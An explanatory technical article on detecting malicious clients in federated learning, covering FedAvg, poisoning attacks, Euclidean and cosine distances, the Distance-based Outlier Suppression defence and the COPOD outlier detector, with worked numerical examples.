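# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning from pairwise distances and outlier scores

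## Federated learning and the problem of malicious updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server. The server merges the results into a shared "global model" and sends it back for more training. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of mobile phones, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but private, and often too large to upload. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among the systems that have adopted it. Hospitals also have reason to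 use it, since privacy concerns make it hard for them to pool patients' scans.

Because the server never sees the data, it cannot check how a client arrived at its result. Some clients may send harmful results, either deliberately or because of a fault, and an ordinary average passes the harm on to everyone. One family of defences measures how far each client's result lies from all the others and gives little weight to outliers. *Suppressing Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Medical Imaging* (Alkhunaizi, Kamzolov and colleagues, 2022) proposed one such defence, Distance-based Outlier Suppression (DOS), for groups of hospitals.

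### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds of them. A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and a round changes that list in four steps:

1. The server sends the current global parameters, θ, to the clients.
2. Each client i starts from θ and trains on its own data for a short while, which leaves it with its own parameters θᵢ.
3. Each client sends an update to the server.
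4. The server combines the updates by a fixed formula, the aggregation rule, and the result is the next global model.

The plain aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. If client i has mᵢ training examples and all the clients together have m, then

θ_new = Σᵢ (mᵢ / m) · θᵢ

Suppose the model had a single parameter, and three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples returned 10.2, 9.9 and 10.1. The new global value would be 0.1 × 10.2 + 0.3 × 9.9 + 0.6 × 10.1 = 10.05. For a real model, the server repeats this sum for every parameter. In many experiments, researchers give each of the n clients the same weight, 1/n, and call that FedAvg too.

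Whether averaging networks works can depend on where their training started. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models from different random starting points, and the averaged model performed badly. When the two models shared a starting point, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either of them. In a round of federated learning, all clients start from the same θ, which also makes it reasonable to compare clients parameter by parameter.

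The word "update" has two meanings. In the original algorithm, a client returns its full parameters θᵢ, and DOS also works on full parameters. Khan and colleagues describe clients that return only the change, θᵢ − θ. Plain averaging produces the same new model under either convention. If the old value in the example was 10, the changes are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, their weighted average is +0.05, and the new value is again 10.05. The conventions give different results when someone multiplies an update by a factor or measures its length or direction, as both attackers and defenders do.

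### How one client can move the average

Suppose a server averages one parameter across four clients with equal weights. Three honest clients send 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The fourth wants the average to be 50, so it sends 4 × 50 − (1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 197. The four values add up to 200, and the server divides by four to get 50. The attacker could make the average exactly −3,000 by sending a different number.

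Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general case. "Byzantine" is an older term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything whatever, through malice or malfunction. Let the server compute any weighted sum of the updates, Σᵢ λᵢVᵢ, with fixed non-zero weights λᵢ, and let U be the vector that the attacker wants as the result. Client n then sends

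Vₙ = (1/λₙ) · U − Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ₙ₎ (λᵢ/λₙ) · Vᵢ

The first term adds U to the sum, and the second cancels what the other clients sent. A smaller weight λₙ only means the attacker has to send a larger vector. Fixed weights therefore don't protect against the attack, whether they are equal or based on the size of each client's dataset.

To make the average exactly U, the attacker must have seen the other updates, and that is a strong assumption. But an attacker who only wants to wreck the model doesn't need to see them. If the fourth client sends 1,000 without knowing the other updates, the average is 250.75.

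### The clients and their data

The number of clients matters for any defence that compares them with each other. Khan and colleagues put the number in cross-device federated learning at between a few thousand and billions. These clients are phones, watches and other small devices, and the server picks only a tiny fraction of them for each round. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are institutions such as banks and hospitals. There are up to about 100 of them, and all of them take part in every round. DOS belongs to the cross-silo setting, and most of its experiments had ten clients. Comparing every pair of so few clients takes little computation. The server receives updates from the same clients in every round, so an attacker can also interfere in every round.

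Clients' datasets usually differ in content as well as size. One hospital may see mostly elderly patients and another mostly children. Such data are heterogeneous, or non-IID, meaning that the clients' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution. McMahan and colleagues note that if examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, would on average equal the loss over all the data. When the data are heterogeneous, a client's loss can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of that overall loss.

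Heterogeneity does some damage even without an attacker, because honest clients pull the model in different directions. It also makes detection harder, because honest updates no longer lie close together. A server that looks for unusual updates has to decide how unusual an honest client's update may be. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) make this limit explicit in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. They assume that the mean squared distance between each honest client's gradient (the direction in which its own loss rises fastest) and the average honest gradient never exceeds a constant, ζ². They call this assumption essential for a meaningful guarantee, but in practice the server isn't given the value of ζ.

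### The threat model

The usual threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do, assumes that the server is trustworthy and that the attacker controls some of the clients. A malicious client can send any vector it likes instead of an honest update. It also receives the global model each round, as other clients do, so the attacker knows the model too. Assumptions about what else the attacker knows vary. Blanchard and colleagues assume that malicious clients can cooperate and that they know the server's aggregation rule and every honest update. This attacker is stronger than most real ones, but a defence that works against it also works against weaker ones.

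Nearly every defence, including DOS, also assumes an honest majority, where more than half of the clients follow the protocol. If half the clients sent one kind of update and half another, a server with only the updates would have no grounds for preferring either group, and with a malicious majority the honest clients would be the outliers. Allouah and colleagues remark that without this assumption the goal of robustness becomes vacuous. Researchers choose how far below half to set the malicious share in their experiments. Khan and colleagues use 20%, which they call a common benchmark, while Alkhunaizi and colleagues mostly use 40%.

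Even if most clients in the population are honest, most of those sampled in a given round may be malicious. Suppose 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random per round. The chance that six or more of the ten are malicious is about 0.6% in any one round, but the chance that this happens at least once in 500 rounds is about 96%. Allouah and colleagues analyse this effect and derive how many clients the server must sample to keep the risk low. A federation of institutions that all take part in every round does not have this problem.

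### Simple attacks, and what attackers want

Four simple attacks recur throughout the experiments:

- **Random noise:** the client sends numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution instead of a trained model.
- **Flipped labels:** the client trains normally, but on examples with wrong labels, so that it might learn to call diseased scans healthy.
- **Scaled update:** the client multiplies its honest update by a large factor.
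- **Reversed update:** the client multiplies its honest update by a negative number, so that it points the opposite way.

Label flipping is data poisoning because the attacker changes only the training data. In the other three attacks, the attacker alters the update itself, which is called model poisoning. Model poisoning is more powerful because it can produce any update that bad data could have produced.

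The effect of scaling or reversing an update depends heavily on whether the client sends its full parameters or only their change from the old global model. Alkhunaizi and colleagues multiplied full parameters, by 100 in one attack and by −0.5 in another. If a parameter's old global value is 10 and its honest new value is 10.1, multiplying the full parameter by −0.5 gives −5.05, which is far from its value in a working model. Multiplying only the change of +0.1 by −0.5 moves the parameter to 9.95, a small step in the wrong direction. Both are reversed updates, but the first is far easier to notice.

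Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) benchmarked 15 attacks and 17 defences in *SoK* and found that noise and sign-flipping attacks are easy to mount and disruptive, but that aggregation rules built on robust statistics, such as the median, largely contain them. Stopping these attacks is therefore fairly weak evidence that a defence is strong. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 prominent papers on defences and found that about 40% relied on simplistic attacks, which can make a defence seem stronger than it is. More careful attackers keep their updates within the spread of the honest ones.

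Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack tries to make the global model worse overall or stop it from learning at all. A targeted attack tries to cause particular mistakes without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. In a backdoor attack, the best-known kind of targeted attack, the attacker trains the model to respond to a trigger, such as a certain sticker on a stop sign. The model works normally when the trigger is absent, but it might mistake a stop sign with the sticker for a speed-limit sign.

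Researchers disagree about whether targeted or untargeted attacks are worse. Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, stress that this selectiveness makes backdoors stealthy and their consequences critical. The two views are compatible, since one concerns the extent of the damage and the other the difficulty of noticing it. DOS defends against untargeted attacks because its designers expected them to do more damage. They also reported that flipping a tiny part of one class left FedAvg's overall accuracy unchanged but reduced accuracy on the class under attack. Overall accuracy can therefore fail to reveal a targeted attack.

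### What the server has to work with

At the end of a round, the server holds one vector from each of the n clients, and each vector may contain millions of numbers. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues used to recognize handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters. With ten clients, the updates to that network would form a table of ten rows and more than 1.6 million columns. The rows aren't labelled as malicious or honest, so the server has no examples from which to learn what an attack looks like.

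The server usually has no clean data either. A European Union briefing on federated learning (2025) notes that the server cannot compare one client's data with another's and may find it hard to judge whether a source is credible. Some defences, such as FLTrust, give the server a small dataset of its own. The server trains on this set and trusts each client according to how closely its update resembles the server's. This works if someone can supply a representative set, but one may not be available for rare diseases whose cases are scattered over many hospitals. Without it, the server can only compare the clients with one another. This is an unsupervised problem, which is why general-purpose outlier detectors are appealing.

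Once the server suspects a client, it can remove the client's update from the round or keep it at a lower weight. Khan and colleagues call these filtering and re-weighing. In the example with 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 197, removing the fourth client gives the honest average of 1.0. If the server cuts the fourth client's weight to 1% and shares the rest equally, the result is 0.99 × 1.0 + 0.01 × 197 = 2.96, almost three times the honest value. At a weight of 0.01% it is 1.02. The remaining damage is the weight times the size of the update, so a larger update needs a lower weight to be safe.

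Removing a suspected client is harmful when the suspicion is wrong. A children's hospital among general hospitals may look odd in every round, and if the server keeps removing it, the model learns nothing from its patients. DOS instead reduces the weight of suspicious clients, which leaves such a hospital some influence. The server also does not have to choose a cut-off or guess in advance how many clients are malicious. The proof by Blanchard and colleagues does not rule out this approach, because it concerns weights that stay fixed whatever the clients send. In DOS the weights depend on the updates, so an attacker who sends a more extreme vector may receive less weight.

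### AUC and F1

Two measures of performance come up repeatedly, both for tasks with two classes, positive and negative. For the global model, a positive may be a scan that shows a disease, and for a detector it may be a malicious client.

AUC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model gives each case a score, and a threshold turns the scores into decisions. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of positives caught against the share of negatives wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Suppose two diseased scans score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The diseased scan scores higher in five of the six diseased-healthy pairs, so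 the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the DOS experiments, AUC measures how well the global model diagnoses disease, not how well attackers are detected. The chest X-ray dataset has 13 disease categories, and Alkhunaizi and colleagues computed an AUC for each and took the plain average. For the skin-lesion dataset, which has seven categories of very unequal size, they averaged the AUC over all pairs of categories.

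F1 judges decisions after someone has fixed the threshold. It combines precision, the share of flagged cases that really are positive, with recall, the share of positives that get flagged:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose four of ten clients are malicious and a detector flags five clients, three of which are malicious. Its precision is 3/5, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 score is 0.67. A detector that flagged all ten clients would be useless, but its F1 score would be 0.57, which is not much lower, because it would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.4. An F1 score therefore means little without knowing what share of the clients was malicious.

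## What Euclidean and cosine distances reveal about an update

Two updates can differ in length, direction or both. DOS compares every pair of clients by Euclidean distance, which is sensitive to both length and direction, and by cosine distance, which is sensitive only to direction. How much cosine distance adds depends on whether the vectors are full model parameters or changes to them.

### Two distances and the identity that links them

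Let a and b be the vectors that two clients send. The length of a, written |a|, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, and φ is the angle between a and b. The two distances are

Euclidean distance: d_E = |a − b| = √ Σₖ (aₖ − bₖ)²

Cosine distance: d_C = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = 1 − cos φ

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors. Multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change the cosine distance.

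The law of cosines links the two distances:

d_E² = |a|² + |b|² − 2|a||b| cos φ

Replacing cos φ with 1 − d_C gives a more useful form:

d_E² = (|a| − |b|)² + 2|a||b| · d_C

The Euclidean distance between two updates depends on their difference in length and their difference in direction, and the server can't tell from a large distance alone which one caused it. If all updates have the same length r, the Euclidean distance d_E and cosine distance d_C satisfy d_E² = 2r² · d_C for every pair, so the two distances can rank pairs of clients differently only when the lengths differ.

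### The distance matrices

With n clients, the server computes two n-by-n matrices, M_E for Euclidean distance and M_C for cosine distance. The entry in row i and column j is the distance between the updates from clients i and j. Each matrix is symmetric with zeros on the diagonal, so ten clients give 45 pairwise distances per matrix. Each row describes one client by its distances to all the others, and Alkhunaizi and colleagues call this description the distance space.

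Suppose a model has two parameters and three honest clients send the changes A = (4, 3), B = (3, 4) and C = (6, 8). C points the same way as B but is twice as long, perhaps because that client took more training steps. A malicious client, D, sends ten times A's change, (40, 30). The Euclidean matrix is

| M_E | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 45.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 0 | 5.0 | 45.2 |
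| C | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0 | 40.5 |
| D | 45.0 | 45.2 | 40.5 | 0 |

and the cosine matrix is

| M_C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| D | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Client D is far from every other client in the Euclidean distance matrix M_E, but its row in the cosine distance matrix M_C is identical to A's, so no method that uses only M_C could distinguish D from A.

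### Four harmful updates

The next table sets the scaled update beside three other harmful ones, each compared with the same honest clients.

| Harmful update | Vector | Euclidean distance to A, B, C | Cosine distance to A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's change times 10 | (40, 30) | 45.0, 45.2, 40.5 | 0, 0.04, 0.04 |
| A's change reversed | (−4, −3) | 10.0, 9.9, 14.9 | 2, 1.96, 1.96 |
| Short, in a wrong direction | (0.3, −0.4) | 5.0, 5.2, 10.2 | 1, 1.28, 1.28 |
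| Random noise | (−12, 5) | 16.1, 15.0, 18.2 | 1.51, 1.25, 1.25 |

The reversed update stands out in both Euclidean and cosine distance, but an attacker can easily make its Euclidean distance look normal by shrinking the update. At (−0.4, −0.3), it is 5.5 from A, about as far as the honest client C is, but its cosine distance from A is still 2.

Only the cosine distances clearly show that the short update is suspicious. Its Euclidean distances to A, B and C are 5.0, 5.2 and 10.2, almost the same as those of the honest client C, which lies 5.4 from A, 5.0 from B and 10.2 from the short update. A short vector is close to zero, so its distance from any honest update is roughly the length of that honest update, whichever direction the short vector points.

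Noise stands out in both measures here because it is long and points in a different direction from the other updates. With only two parameters, it could have pointed in a similar direction by chance, but with a million, random noise is almost exactly at right angles to any given vector, so its cosine distance from that vector is close to 1.

*FLAME* (2021), a defence against backdoors, describes three kinds of malicious model. The first has the wrong angle, the second is too long, and the third is trained under constraints that keep both its angle and its length from being unusual. Neither cosine nor Euclidean distance is much use against the third kind, and FLAME tries to remove its effect by adding random noise to the global model.

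### Full parameters or changes

These examples used changes, but DOS as published compares full local parameters. Each client's full parameters are its change plus θ, the global model that every client started from. Subtracting one client's parameters from another's cancels θ, so Euclidean distances are the same either way. Cosine distances differ because an angle depends on the origin from which the vectors are measured.

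If θ is (100, 100), A's full parameters are (104, 103), B's are (103, 104), and those of the client that reversed A's change are (96, 97).

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance, changes | Cosine distance, full parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, both honest | 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.000047 |
| A and the reversed client | 10.0 | 2 | 0.000050 |
| B and the reversed client | 9.9 | 1.96 | 0.00000006 |

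When distances are computed from the clients' changes, the reversed client is about 50 times as far from A as B is. When they are computed from full parameters, the two distances from A are nearly equal, and B appears much closer to the attacker than to the honest client A. θ makes up most of each full parameter vector, so all three vectors point in almost the same direction.

The small size of the numbers does no harm in itself. COPOD, the outlier detector in DOS, works from tail probabilities, which depend on the order of the values. The trouble is that the order has changed too. The example is extreme because the reversed change runs almost parallel to θ. In a model with millions of parameters, a change is more likely to lie nearly at right angles to θ. If it is also short compared with θ, all the full vectors have almost the same length, and the identity gives

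d_C ≈ d_E² / (2|θ|²)

In that case, M_C ranks the clients almost exactly as M_E does, so cosine distance on full parameters adds little unless a client sends a vector quite unlike a trained model.

In one attack in the DOS experiments, one client multiplied its full parameters by 100 and another by −0.5. Alkhunaizi and colleagues credit the combination of Euclidean and cosine distances with handling both positive and negative scaling, but Euclidean distance alone would have exposed both clients. Multiplying (104, 103) by −0.5 moves it 220 units, while the honest clients A and B are 1.4 apart. The DOS paper has no experiment with only one of the two distance matrices, so only geometric reasoning supports adding the second.

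The convention also affects what an attacker can hide by scaling. *FLAME* computes cosine distances between full weight vectors, on the grounds that scaling leaves angles unchanged. This is true if the attacker scales the full vector, but scaling only the change can alter the angle. If the attacker multiplies client A's change by ten, A's full parameters become (140, 130), at a cosine distance of 0.0005 from the honest version, which is eleven times the distance between A and B.

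Researchers have not settled on whether to compare clients' full weights or the changes in those weights. *Opinion Dynamics-based Coalition Formation for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous IoT Systems* (2026), which groups devices with similar data, compares full weights using both Euclidean and cosine distance. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) computes cosines between changes. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) also defines an update under FedAvg as the change. A finding about cosine distance under one convention may not hold under the other.

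### Distances among millions of coordinates

Two-dimensional pictures are also misleading because honest updates to a large model are very noisy. Suppose each honest update is a common part plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. Each client's noise then has length about s = σ√d, and the expected squared distance between two honest clients is 2dσ², so they are about 1.41s apart. This distance hardly varies in high dimension. For the digit network with 1,663,370 parameters, its standard deviation would be about 0.05% of its mean.

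An attacker can exploit this by sending the common part plus a harmful deviation of length s, at right angles to the honest clients' noise. The malicious update is then 1.41s from every honest update, the same distance as between honest updates. If the deviation is half as long, the distance falls to 1.12s, so the malicious update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other. If several malicious clients send the same deviation, it does not cancel in the average, whereas the honest clients' noise partly cancels because it points in many directions.

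*Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that such concealment is easiest late in training, when honest changes shrink until they are mostly noise, and concludes that ranking clients by distance then fails completely. This conclusion is too strong, because the paper's calculation shows only that the distances for honest and malicious clients are of the same order of magnitude. If honest distances varied by only 0.05%, a 10% gap would be obvious. But real clients differ in data and noise, and an attacker can hide among those differences.

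Cosine distance has a similar weakness when the server applies it to changes. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the average cosine similarity between the changes of 50 honest clients per round, on text from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Under FedAvg the changes were almost orthogonal (at right angles), and other tasks gave similar results. Honest clients are then at a cosine distance of about 1 from each other, and so is a client that sends random noise. A reversed update is also hard to detect. If the typical cosine between honest changes were 0.05, an honest client would be at a distance of 0.95 from the others, and a client that reversed its change would be at 1.05. Hospitals with thousands of scans each may agree more than individual website users, so this result need not carry over to DOS.

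Updates from honest clients can even point in opposite directions. *Clustered Federated Learning* trained a digit classifier with two honest clients whose data no single model could fit. The average of their updates went to zero, but the individual updates did not become small. The two updates must therefore have been opposite, at a cosine distance of 2.

A few large coordinates can also largely determine the cosine between two updates. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) points out that most parameters of a large network have little effect on the angle, so an attacker can copy the largest coordinates and corrupt the rest. For example, suppose an update has ten coordinates of 10 and 990 coordinates of 0.1, and an attacker keeps the ten but reverses the sign of the 990. The cosine between the original and the altered update is (1,000 − 9.9) / (1,000 + 9.9) = 0.98, so the cosine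 distance is only 0.02, even though 99% of the coordinates now have the wrong sign. The Euclidean distance is 6.3, which is small compared with the update's length of 31.8. *FedSECA* instead compares signs, taking the share of coordinates that agree minus the share that disagree, which gives −0.98 in this example.

### Manhattan distance and the multi-metric method

In *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses by adding a third measure, Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between matching coordinates. The points (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance and 7 apart in Manhattan distance.

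Huang and colleagues based their reasoning on the "curse of dimensionality". As the number of dimensions d grows, the distances to the nearest and farthest of a set of random points, D_min and D_max, become almost equal in relative terms. Under certain conditions, the relative contrast, (D_max − D_min) / D_min, goes to zero. Huang and colleagues then compared only the numerator, D_max − D_min, for the two distances. It grows in proportion to √d for Manhattan distance but stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance, so they concluded that Manhattan distance discriminates better.

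The conclusion does not follow. Manhattan distances themselves grow in proportion to d and Euclidean distances in proportion to √d, so dividing by D_min gives a relative contrast that shrinks as 1/√d in both cases. One of the papers they cite in support is titled *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*.

A better reason to include Manhattan distance is that it separates concentrated changes from spread-out ones. A change of 1 in a single coordinate has length 1 by both measures. A change of 0.01 in each of 10,000 coordinates also has Euclidean length 1, but its Manhattan length is 100. This matters for the PGD (projected gradient descent) attack, in which the attacker pulls the poisoned model back to within a fixed Euclidean distance of the global model. That step limits the Manhattan length of the change much less than its Euclidean length.

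The method works as follows:

1. For each client, the server computes the Manhattan and Euclidean lengths of the change from the global model, and the cosine between the client's full parameters and the global model.
2. For each of these three numbers, it adds up the absolute differences between this client and every other client. The three sums form a vector x.
3. It computes the score √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the three sums across clients.
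4. It discards a fixed fraction of the clients, those with the highest scores, and averages the rest.

The third step, whitening, puts the measures on a common scale and avoids counting the same information twice. If the Manhattan sums had a standard deviation of 200 and the cosine sums had one of 0.001, adding them directly would make the cosine irrelevant. If the two were uncorrelated, whitening would turn sums of 600 and 0.003 into 3 and 3, for a score of √(9 + 9) = 4.2. When two measures rise and fall together, as Manhattan and Euclidean length often do, the inverse covariance matrix reduces their joint influence. The weights change every round because the covariance matrix Σ does.

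This method summarizes each client's update relative to the global model and compares the summaries, whereas DOS compares the updates directly. A change and its exact reverse have the same Manhattan and Euclidean lengths, and the full parameters they produce may have nearly the same cosine with θ. The method was designed for backdoor attacks, which do not usually reverse updates.

Huang and colleagues tested every combination of measures on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The hardest attack was a version of PGD in which the attacker also trained on rare examples that honest clients lacked. One of the ten clients in a round was malicious and attacked every tenth round. Backdoor accuracy is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the global model misclassifies as the attacker wants.

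| Measures | Backdoor accuracy, PGD | Backdoor accuracy, PGD with rare examples |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 25.56% | 64.80% |
| Euclidean | 17.78% | 54.08% |
| Cosine | 30.00% | 66.84% |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.63% | 67.35% |
| Euclidean and cosine | 16.11% | 63.78% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 23.68% | 6.63% |
| All three | 0.56% | 3.06% |

Plain FedAvg had backdoor accuracies of 14.44% and 55.10%, so each measure used alone was about as bad as no defence or worse. Combining Euclidean and cosine distance did not help either. DOS uses the same two distances, but it applies them to pairs of clients and was not part of this test. Manhattan distance helped only in combination with cosine. Whitening mattered as much as the choice of measures. Dividing each measure by its maximum instead of whitening raised backdoor accuracy under the harder attack from 3.06% to 62.24%.

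The advantage was smaller when there were many attackers. In a test where four of ten clients each planted a piece of a shared trigger, the method let through 9.98%. Three older defences each let through less, but all three lowered the model's ordinary accuracy.

### Layerwise cosine distance and other later choices

Later researchers have also questioned whether a server should compare whole models at once. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) uses an image network whose first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and whose first convolutional layer has about 600, so a distance over the whole vector mostly measures the dense layer. The paper therefore splits each update by layer, runs the aggregation rule separately on each layer, and joins the results. It also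 replaces Euclidean distance with cosine distance and shortens any update longer than the median length.

Long updates need to be shortened because cosine distance ignores length. Otherwise, a rule could select an update with a good direction and an enormous length. García-Márquez and colleagues found this especially damaging in EfficientNet-B0, a larger image network, where such updates could make the model useless. They also argue that equal lengths make cosine and Euclidean rankings equivalent, so existing robustness guarantees carry over. But short updates aren't lengthened, so the lengths are only roughly equal and the rankings only roughly equivalent.

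One rule they tested, Blanchard and colleagues' Krum, keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbours. The figures below are average accuracies without an attack. In the face-photo data, each client held pictures of one celebrity.

| Version of Krum | CIFAR-10 | Face photos, heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 72.4% |
| Layerwise | 86.5% | 71.2% |
| Cosine | 83.6% | 87.0% |
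| Layerwise and cosine | 87.1% | 88.5% |

García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that splitting by layer helps more in EfficientNet, which spreads its parameters over many layers. The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, but the face-photo results do not, although both used EfficientNet. When some clients trained on random labels, the combined version reached 88.7% on the face photos, against 72.3% for the original. The gain was nearly the same with and without attackers, so most of it probably comes from choosing better among honest updates. The only attack in the study was label flipping.

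Other defences use a distance measure suited to what they compare. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) compares how clients' models respond to the same inputs. It uses Pearson distance, which is cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean, because Euclidean and Manhattan distances are sensitive to differences in scale. *MARS* (2025) compares sets of numbers derived from each client's model, using Wasserstein distance, which does not depend on the order of the numbers. On CIFAR-10, under one backdoor attack, MARS caught every malicious client and flagged no honest ones. With Euclidean distance instead, it caught 35% of the malicious clients and flagged 51% of the honest ones, and cosine distance did no better.

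*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via QUBO-Based Client Selection on Quantum Annealers* (Ferenczi, Samanta et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how Euclidean and cosine distance complement each other. Ferenczi and colleagues score clients' updates with each distance and check for a clear gap between the scores of accepted and rejected clients. In their experiments with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, a clear gap sometimes appeared in Euclidean distance but never in cosine distance. This result depends on their thresholds and on their use of only the 1,000 most variable coordinates for the cosine. For cases where neither distance shows a gap, they add a penalty for pairs of clients that are very close together, since colluding attackers may resemble each other more than honest clients do.

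## How COPOD turns a table into outlier scores

A distance matrix describes each client by a row of numbers, but a server needs a single number per client to weight its clients. DOS gets that number from COPOD (Copula-Based Outlier Detection), which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2020) designed for tables of any kind. COPOD needs no labels or training. It calculates how far into the tail of its column each value lies, then adds up the results along each row.

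### Tail probabilities in one column

Take a column of n numbers. Its empirical distribution function gives, for any x, the share of the numbers that are no larger than x:

F̂(x) = (number of values ≤ x) / n

The empirical cumulative distribution function estimates the distribution that a column's numbers came from. Its graph is a staircase that rises at each value in the column. SciPy's *ecdf* is a standard Python implementation.

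COPOD uses F̂(x) as the left tail probability of x. The right tail probability is the share of the numbers that are at least as large as x. Both shares count x itself, so neither can fall below 1/n. Li and colleagues compute the right tail by reversing the sign of every number in the column and computing the left tail of the result. Using 1 − F̂(x) instead would give the largest value a right tail probability of zero, and the next step takes a logarithm, which is undefined at zero.

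The negative natural logarithm turns a small probability into a large score. For the column 2, 3, 4, 5, 16:

| Value | Left tail | Right tail | −ln(left) | −ln(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/5 | 5/5 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0 | 1.61 |

The tails alone make 2 as unusual on the low side as 16 is on the high side, although 16 lies much farther from the other numbers. COPOD therefore also computes the column's skewness, which shows on which side the longer tail lies:

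b = [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)³] / s³

Here x̄ is the mean and s is the standard deviation, computed with n − 1. In the example the mean is 6, so the deviations are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 10. Their cubes average 180 and s³ is about 185.3, so b is about 0.97. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and makes the large ones dominate, so a positive b means a long right tail. COPOD then treats the right tail as suspicious, or the left tail if b is negative.

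### The published algorithm

The algorithm first goes through the columns and then through the rows. For each column j:

1. Compute the left tail probability Lᵢⱼ and the right tail probability Rᵢⱼ of the value in every row i.
2. Compute the skewness bⱼ. The chosen tail Wᵢⱼ is Lᵢⱼ if bⱼ is negative and Rᵢⱼ otherwise.

For each row i:

3. Add up −ln Lᵢⱼ over all columns to get the left sum.
4. Add up −ln Rᵢⱼ over all columns to get the right sum.
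5. Add up −ln Wᵢⱼ over all columns to get the skewness-chosen sum.
6. The outlier score is the largest of the three sums.

Skewness can affect the score only when the table has at least two columns. With one column, the chosen tail is always one of the two that the maximum already includes. The next table adds a second column with a skewness of −0.97. COPOD therefore chooses the left tail in column 2, while it chooses the right tail in column 1.

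| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Left sum | Right sum | Chosen sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 1.83 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 16 | 1.83 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 4 | 19 | 0.51 | 2.12 | 0.51 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 5 | 17 | 0.73 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 3.22 |

Row 5 is the clear outlier, with a very high value in one column and a very low value in the other. Only the skewness-chosen sum counts both, because the left sum misses the high value and the right sum misses the low one. Without the skewness-chosen sum, row 3 would have the highest score and row 5 the second lowest.

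Because the score is a sum, a high score is easy to trace to particular columns. Li and colleagues do this for a malignant cell sample in a breast-cancer dataset and find that three of its nine measurements account for most of its score.

### The copula in the name

A copula describes how the columns of a table depend on each other, separately from the distribution of each column. Replacing every value with its percentile within its column gives all columns the same uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so any pattern that remains between them is dependence. The copula is the joint distribution function of these percentiles.

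Sklar's theorem, from 1959, says that every joint distribution splits into these two parts:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d))

F₁ to F_d are the distribution functions of the individual columns, and C is the copula, which is unique if the columns are continuous. If two columns always rise and fall together, the chance that both values are in their lowest tenth is 0.1, compared with 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the columns were independent. Each column has the same distribution in both cases, and only the copula differs.

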